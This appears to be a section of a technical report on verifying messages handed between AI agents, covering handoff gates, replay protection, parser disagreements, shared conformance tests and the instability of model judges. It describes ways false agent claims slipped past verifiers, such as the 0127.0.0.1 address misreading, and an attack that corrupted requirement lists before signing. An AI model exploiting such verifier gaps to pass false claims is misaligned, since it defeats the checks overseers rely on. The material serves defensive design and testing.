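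| Source | The research agent left out the email's label | Refuse at step 7: LABEL_MISSING | The research agent adds the label and resends |
| Recipient | The research agent addressed the quote to the auditing agent | The auditing agent's gate refuses at step 8: RECIPIENT_BARRED | Someone with authority over the finance record decides whether to release it |
| Expiry | The quote arrives at 10:16 | Refuse at step 5: EXPIRED | The research agent rechecks the price and sends a new quote |
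| Policy version | The gate switched to policy 3.4 at 10:02 | Marked at step 6, refused at step 8: POLICY_CHANGED | The research agent sends a payload based only on the finance record |

Only the valid envelope's nonce enters the record. If the orchestrator had copied that envelope to the auditing agent, the auditing agent's gate would have rejected it at step 4 as WRONG_ADDRESSEE.

### The gap between check and use

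A correct verdict may no longer hold if something changes after the check but before the agent uses the payload. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The payload itself is the most obvious thing that can change, so the gate should pass exactly the bytes it hashed in step 3 to the program that builds the model's context. Nothing may rewrite those bytes on the way, including a model that shortens long messages.

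The record of accepted messages can also change, which is why looking up a nonce and storing it must be a single operation. The program around the gate can achieve this with one database transaction:

```
begin a transaction and take the write lock
read the clock and the record of accepted messages
run the gate
if it accepts: store the nonce, the verdict and the payload's bytes
commit
only after the commit succeeds, pass those bytes to the agent
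```

ZeroGate works much the same way, but it stores a receipt with the nonce and leaves the caller to keep the request. Wang tested its transaction with eight processes that held different valid passes but shared a spending limit of three units. ZeroGate allowed three requests and refused the other five. If the database reports an error during the commit, ZeroGate refuses the request, even though the database may already have stored the nonce. This can block a legitimate action, but it prevents the same action from being allowed twice.

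The gate has to read the clock after it acquires the lock. An earlier version of ZeroGate read the clock first and then waited for other processes to finish, so it could accept a pass that had expired during the wait. After fixing this, Wang held the lock until a pass expired and confirmed that the waiting gate refused it. He then repeated all the cloud and fault experiments.

A crash just after the commit leaves the quote recorded as accepted even though the writing agent never received it, and the gate will refuse a second copy as a repeat. Wang reproduced this by killing a process after ZeroGate had approved a file upload but before the upload began. ZeroGate refused to approve the same pass again, and the test program completed the upload from a saved copy of the request. ZeroGate has no automatic recovery, and this method works only until the pass expires.

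Storing the payload's bytes with the nonce, as in the steps above, lets a restarted agent collect the quote without a new message. But the stored bytes don't show whether the agent acted on the payload before the crash, so for a payment, the bank or payment service also has to recognise a repeated request number. In Wang's test, the storage service blocked repeats by refusing to overwrite an existing file.

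Long tasks need a further check before the agent acts, because the rules or the facts may have changed since the gate accepted the payload. The agent can't run the whole gate again, since step 5 would find the nonce stored the first time and reject the payload as a repeat. The second check should instead cover the policy version, any revocations, the recipient's permission and whether the sources are still current. For a payment order, it should also repeat the expiry check. ZeroGate's storage service does this for every request, including retries.

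Wang and colleagues apply this principle to engineering simulations that may run for hours. If a simulation's permission expires during a run, their design lets the simulation finish, because stopping it could permanently destroy results. The system keeps the output separate until it has checked that output against the current versions and rules. Similarly, the writing agent could finish its purchase proposal after the policy changes, but the program around it would hold the proposal until the second check passes.

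### Time and message size

Ghosh timed two PCM verifiers, both written in Python, on one Apple computer. The reference verifier took a median of 1.22 milliseconds per message and checked 99% of messages within 2.42 milliseconds. For the standalone verifier, these times were 0.80 and 1.81 milliseconds. The table gives the median size of honest messages and the standalone verifier's typical time.

| Contents of the message | Size | Compared with the same request without proof | Time |
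|---|---|---|---|
| A grant only | 1.9 KB | 4.5 times | 0.45 ms |
| Claim that tests passed | 4.2 KB | 9.2 times | 0.99 ms |
| Claim that the agent reached a web host | 4.2 KB | 9.5 times | 0.99 ms |
| Claim that the agent wrote a file | 4.4 KB | 7.4 times | 0.99 ms |
| Claim that a person approved | 6.1 KB | 13.0 times | 1.25 ms |
| Three claims with evidence | 11.7 KB | 16.2 times | About 2.4 ms |

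Most of the extra size comes from the log records and the data that proves they are in the log. An 11.7 KB message would use about 3,000 tokens of a model's context, but only the verifier needs to read the evidence. The sender waits longer, because the log takes about a second to publish a signed checkpoint that covers a new record.

These times don't include the source-label and recipient checks that the supplier quote needs. Ghosh found that signature checks and hashing take up most of the verification time, so the gate's running time should grow mainly with the number of signed source records. The transaction adds more time. In ZeroGate, the final step took a median of about 7 milliseconds when the approval was ready in advance. That step included rebuilding the request, checking the pass and saving the nonce to disk. Wang used different hardware and software from Ghosh, so the difference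 between their times doesn't show how much time the database alone adds.

Wang also tested whether getting approval early saves time. When workers requested approval after picking up a task, 95% of requests cleared the final step within 25 milliseconds with one worker and within 334 milliseconds with 32. With approval ready in advance, those figures fell to 11.4 and 9.8 milliseconds. But the whole job took longer on average, rising from 53 to 4,257 milliseconds with one worker, because each approved request had to wait for the rest of its batch. Early approval therefore helps only when the work would have waited anyway, as with a report finished before its scheduled release.

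## Making independent verifiers reach the same verdict

An auditor who rechecks the supplier quote next year may use a different program from the writing agent's gate, perhaps in another programming language. Even if both programs follow the same rules and neither calls a model, they can reach different verdicts, because the libraries they use to turn text into numbers, web addresses and file paths may interpret the same text differently.

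Ghosh treats such disagreements as a security problem, because an attacker can look for the most permissive verifier and send false messages to it. The disagreements also hurt honest senders, who can't tell whether a message that passes one verifier will pass the next.

### Three texts that programs read differently

JSON allows the number 1e400, a one followed by 400 zeros. The largest number that fits the 64-bit format most programs use is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so some JSON parsers report an error and others return infinity. The two verifiers that Ghosh tested handled such numbers differently and returned different kinds of result for the same message. Infinity is also dangerous in a policy check because it satisfies any condition of the form "at least b". PCM now treats a number outside the 64-bit range as a parsing error, and the verifier refuses the whole message.

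An earlier draft of PCM accepted false claims because it read the internet address 0127.0.0.1 differently from macOS. The draft followed an old function called inet_aton, which treats a number with a leading zero as base 8. Since 127 in base 8 is 87 in decimal, PCM read the address as 87.0.0.1. macOS ignores the leading zero and connects to 127.0.0.1, which is the computer itself. When a program on a Mac fetched a page from 0127.0.0.1, the verifiers therefore counted the false claim that the agent had reached 87.0.0.1 as proven. Seven false messages in Ghosh's benchmark passed this way. PCM now reads a numeric internet address only if it consists of four decimal numbers without leading zeros, and it marks a claim that depends on any other spelling as unproven.

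The third case involves the values true and 1, which Python's ordinary equality test treats as equal. Suppose a person approves a tool call with the amount set to `true`, and the agent presents that approval with a request for an amount of 1. A verifier using Python's test would match the two. PCM instead compares their canonical bytes, `{"amount":true}` and `{"amount":1}`, which differ, so the claim fails and the verifier rejects the message.

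### The strict-reading rule

Ghosh derives a general rule from cases like these. Let p₁ to pₖ be the programs that might interpret a field, such as the verifier's library, a browser and the system that made a connection. Let G be a simple grammar, defined character by character, on which those programs are known to agree. The value of a text x is then:

`value(x) = p₁(x)  if x ∈ G and p₁(x) = p₂(x) = … = pₖ(x)`

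`value(x) = none   otherwise`

For internet addresses of this type, G contains texts made of four numbers from 0 to 255, separated by dots and without leading zeros. The text 127.0.0.1 belongs to G and has a value, but 0127.0.0.1 has no value because its first number has a leading zero.

A verifier can prove a claim from x only if x has a value, which means every program on the list reads x the same way. An attacker therefore can't exploit a difference between the program that made a connection and the library that later checks it. The guarantee covers only the programs on the list, so a designer who forgets one can leave a gap. Ghosh found most of the known gaps only by attacking his own software or running the benchmark.

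PCM's verdict on a field without a value depends on whether the sender could have written the field differently. An agent that has fetched a page from an oddly spelled address can't change the record of that fetch, so PCM marks the claim as unproven, and the message may still be accepted. The sender does control the text of its own claim, so PCM marks a claim as failed if, for example, it gives a relative file path, which doesn't identify one exact file. A handoff gate with only two verdicts would refuse a payload or envelope in which any required field had no value.

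### What the rule costs honest senders

To measure the cost, Ghosh included 35 true messages in unusual encodings. PCM accepted 5, marked 12 as accepted but unproven, and rejected 18.

Eleven of the 12 unproven messages contained internet addresses in forms such as hexadecimal or a single large number. The twelfth lacked the setting that asks the verifier to compare an approval with the current request. The 18 rejections had several causes:

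- Some file names matched the real file only because the Mac's disk ignored capital letters or treated two encodings of an accented letter as the same.
- Some file paths passed through a link to another folder.
- Some whole numbers appeared as 12000.0 or 1.2e4.
- One kind of message began with a byte-order mark, an invisible character that some programs put at the start of a text file.

Honest messages would be refused less often in ordinary use than in these results, because Ghosh deliberately chose unusual encodings. None of the 83 honest messages in the main group failed because of an encoding, although he had moved four fetches with unusual addresses out of that group. An honest sender can often correct the problem after a refusal, for instance by following PCM's instructions for rewriting an address. In the supplier quote, the research agent would have to write the price as 48200 rather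 than 4.82e4.

### Closed records and written steps

A format that lets programs ignore unknown fields can make old and new verifiers disagree. Suppose a later version of the envelope adds a field that forbids use before 10:10. A new gate would refuse the quote at 10:05, while an old gate that ignored the field would accept it. PCM's closed records, which allow no unknown fields, prevent this. But a new field then requires a new version of the format, and older verifiers can't accept messages that use it.

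A specification also needs to describe each check in steps instead of naming a library function, because the function can change. For example, Python's standard function for splitting web addresses has handled the brackets in `http://[::1]@api.example.com/` in three ways across its releases. Brackets normally enclose an IPv6 address, but here they appear before the @ sign, where a user name goes. As a result, PCM verifiers running on two different Python releases gave the same message different verdicts, "accept" and "accept-unproven". The PCM specification now has its own bracket rule, which a verifier applies before it calls the library.

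Regular expressions cause a similar problem. A dot matches any character except a line break, but Python excludes one line-break character and JavaScript excludes four, so the same envelope could be valid in one language and invalid in the other. Ghosh replaced the dot with an explicit list of excluded characters.

Two rules can both prevent replays but lead to different verdicts on later messages. For example, when its record of accepted messages is full, a receiver could remove the entry that arrived first or the one with the earliest timestamp. PCM's specification requires removal in order of arrival so that all verifiers make the same choice.

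### Lookup tables fixed by digest

Verifiers also need the same reference data. PCM uses a lookup table to decide what kind of tool an agent called. For example, a claim that software tests passed needs a record from a tool that can run shell commands. If the tool isn't in the table, the verifier can't classify it and marks the claim as unproven.

In an early draft, the software built this table from whichever policy packs (add-ons with extra rules) an operator had installed. Installing a pack could change the verdict on a message that had already been sent, and verifiers with different versions of the table disagreed. Ghosh therefore made the table a fixed part of the protocol, with 54 tool names in six classes, and published its SHA-256 digest. A verifier can check that its own copy has the same digest before using the table.

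The same method works for the handoff gate's list of trust levels and its table of which keys may sign for which sources. The operator can still change either one, but the gate's log should record which digest applied to each verdict.

### Shared test cases

Even a detailed specification leaves room for mistakes, so PCM comes with 187 test cases and their expected results. The expected result is "accept" for 30 cases, "accept-unproven" for 46 and "reject" for 110. The remaining case is the number 1e400, which the verifier must refuse as unreadable.

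A verifier passes a test case only if it returns the expected verdict, the expected result for each part of the message, and the expected list of skipped checks. Its human-readable explanations don't have to match, so developers can translate or improve them without affecting conformance.

The tests also allow for simpler verifiers. A Level 1 verifier checks signatures, permissions and delivery but not the evidence behind claims, so it can never mark a claim as proven. It may return "accept-unproven" for a message that a full verifier would reject because of bad evidence. Two organisations that compare verdicts therefore have to use verifiers of the same level.

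Ratify uses the same approach on a smaller scale. Its *Conformance suite* has 59 shared cases, and a version in any new programming language must pass all of them before developers merge it. The six envelopes in the previous section would be a good first set of cases for the handoff gate. The operator should add cases at the edges of each rule, such as a price of 1e400, an expiry at exactly the permitted limit and a message with an unknown field.

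### The two-verifier test

Ghosh compared the verdicts of PCM's reference verifier with those of the standalone one, a program of about 1,200 lines that shares no code with it. On the first full run of the benchmark, the two verifiers disagreed on 5 of 879 messages, all because of numbers like 1e400. He then fixed the rule for numbers and two other faults, and added 47 messages to test the changes. After that, the verifiers agreed on all 926 messages, including the reasons for their verdicts.

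Both Python programs come from the same project, so if Ghosh misunderstood part of his own specification, he could have put the same mistake into both. A verifier written by another team in another language would be a much harder test, particularly since several of the known disagreements are between programs in different languages.

Verifiers can also agree on a wrong verdict. In the first run, both accepted the seven false messages about 87.0.0.1 and six messages that relied on a person's approval of a smaller or different request. Comparing the verifiers could not have revealed these 13 errors. Ghosh found them because he had labelled every message according to what had really happened.

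### What to store for a later check

The table lists the inputs that an auditor needs to repeat each of the five checks.

| Check | From the message | From the receiving side |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The envelope and payload exactly as they arrived | The public keys, with the dates when each was valid, replaced or revoked |
| Source | The input list, source labels and signed source records | The keys allowed to sign for each source, and the order of the trust levels |
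| Recipient | The addressee, the recipient lists and any signed releases | The agent's name, purpose and group memberships, and the policy text |
| Expiry and repetition | The issue time, expiry time and nonce | The clock reading, clock allowance, record of accepted messages and revocation list |
| Policy version | The policy digests in the envelope and source records | The gate's policy, compatibility table and lowest acceptable version |

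The operator should also keep the gate program, its settings and the versions of its libraries. An archive must store the original bytes, because parsing a message and writing it out again could remove the feature that caused a refusal, such as a repeated field.

If the gate logs its verdicts in order, an auditor can start with one saved copy of the record of accepted messages and rebuild its later states. This takes less space than saving the whole record with every verdict. If the operator has deleted a refused payload, the auditor can still verify the signature on the envelope, but has to trust the gate's log for the payload's digest.

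Alshammari and Bahsi would require each replacement key to have a new identifier and the old public key to stay on file. A revocation record should state when the revocation took effect and any known period when the key was compromised. The auditor should get the digests of the approved keys through a separate trusted channel, since someone who could alter the archive could otherwise replace both the messages and the keys. The researchers' prototype stores a copy of the key list but does not check for revocations. They also warn that a time in a signed record is the signer's own statement, not independent evidence of when something happened.

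Stored inputs can also be used to test a new rule before anyone relies on it. Chen and colleagues ran a new gate over their recorded handoffs without calling the models again. The gate looked for signs that an attacker had corrupted a list of requirements before signing. It blocked every harmful decision that had resulted from this attack, but it also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The researchers had drawn the gate's word lists from the attacks' fixed wording, so the gate would probably catch fewer attacks in practice.

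### Why a model judge gives different answers

Storing a model judge's input doesn't guarantee a repeatable verdict. A language model gives every possible next token a score. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same message should produce the same answer. In practice, the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the numbers can change the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on 2025 work by He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a model server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore get different answers even if the calculation is deterministic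 for a given batch, because the user doesn't control which other requests arrive at the same time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They ran the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, and the highest-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). Nothing changed when they ran the texts alone a second time, so batching caused the changes. At all 62 positions, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

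These small differences can add up, because each token a model generates depends on the earlier ones. In a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated texts differed by at least one token between the two batch sizes. Extra training reduced this to 38.1% but made the answers slightly less accurate.

An operator could easily miss the problem in testing, because a judge that seems repeatable on one set of messages may behave differently on slightly shorter ones. On one type of graphics processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences for texts of 512 tokens in batches of 8, 16 or 32. For texts of 384 tokens, the gap between the top two scores changed at about 54% of positions in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in batches of 32.

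### How often the verdicts change

A difference in a model's output matters to a gate only if it changes the verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four commercial models as judges choosing the better of two answers. Each model ran every comparison ten times at temperature zero, with its version held constant. On one standard set of prompts, 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts flipped, compared with 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The highest rate for any judge in the study was 9.7%.

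Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%.

These judges assessed the quality of answers, so the rates may differ for a judge that decides whether a message is safe. Ayyagari used a single cloud platform and did not isolate the causes of the changes. These mostly averaged out when he ranked models over hundreds of prompts, and Gemini's lists of the top models stayed the same in all ten runs. A gate doesn't benefit from this averaging because it decides on each message separately.

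### Making a model repeatable

Engineers can remove much of this variation. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, no token changed at any of the 32,640 positions. They estimate that this takes about twice the memory and computation. Software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size can also slow a model down by about half. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repeatability as a solvable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

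These methods work best when an operator runs the model on its own computers and keeps the weights, software and hardware settings. A customer of a commercial service usually can't control those details, and fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, the outputs still diverged at a small number of positions.

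The model may also become unavailable before the audit. Ayyagari planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew it during the study. By contrast, an auditor can recompute a SHA-256 digest years later with any correct program.

An operator who still wants a model's opinion can store it as another input to the gate. An auditor can then confirm that the gate applied its rules correctly to that opinion, but not that the model would give the same opinion again.
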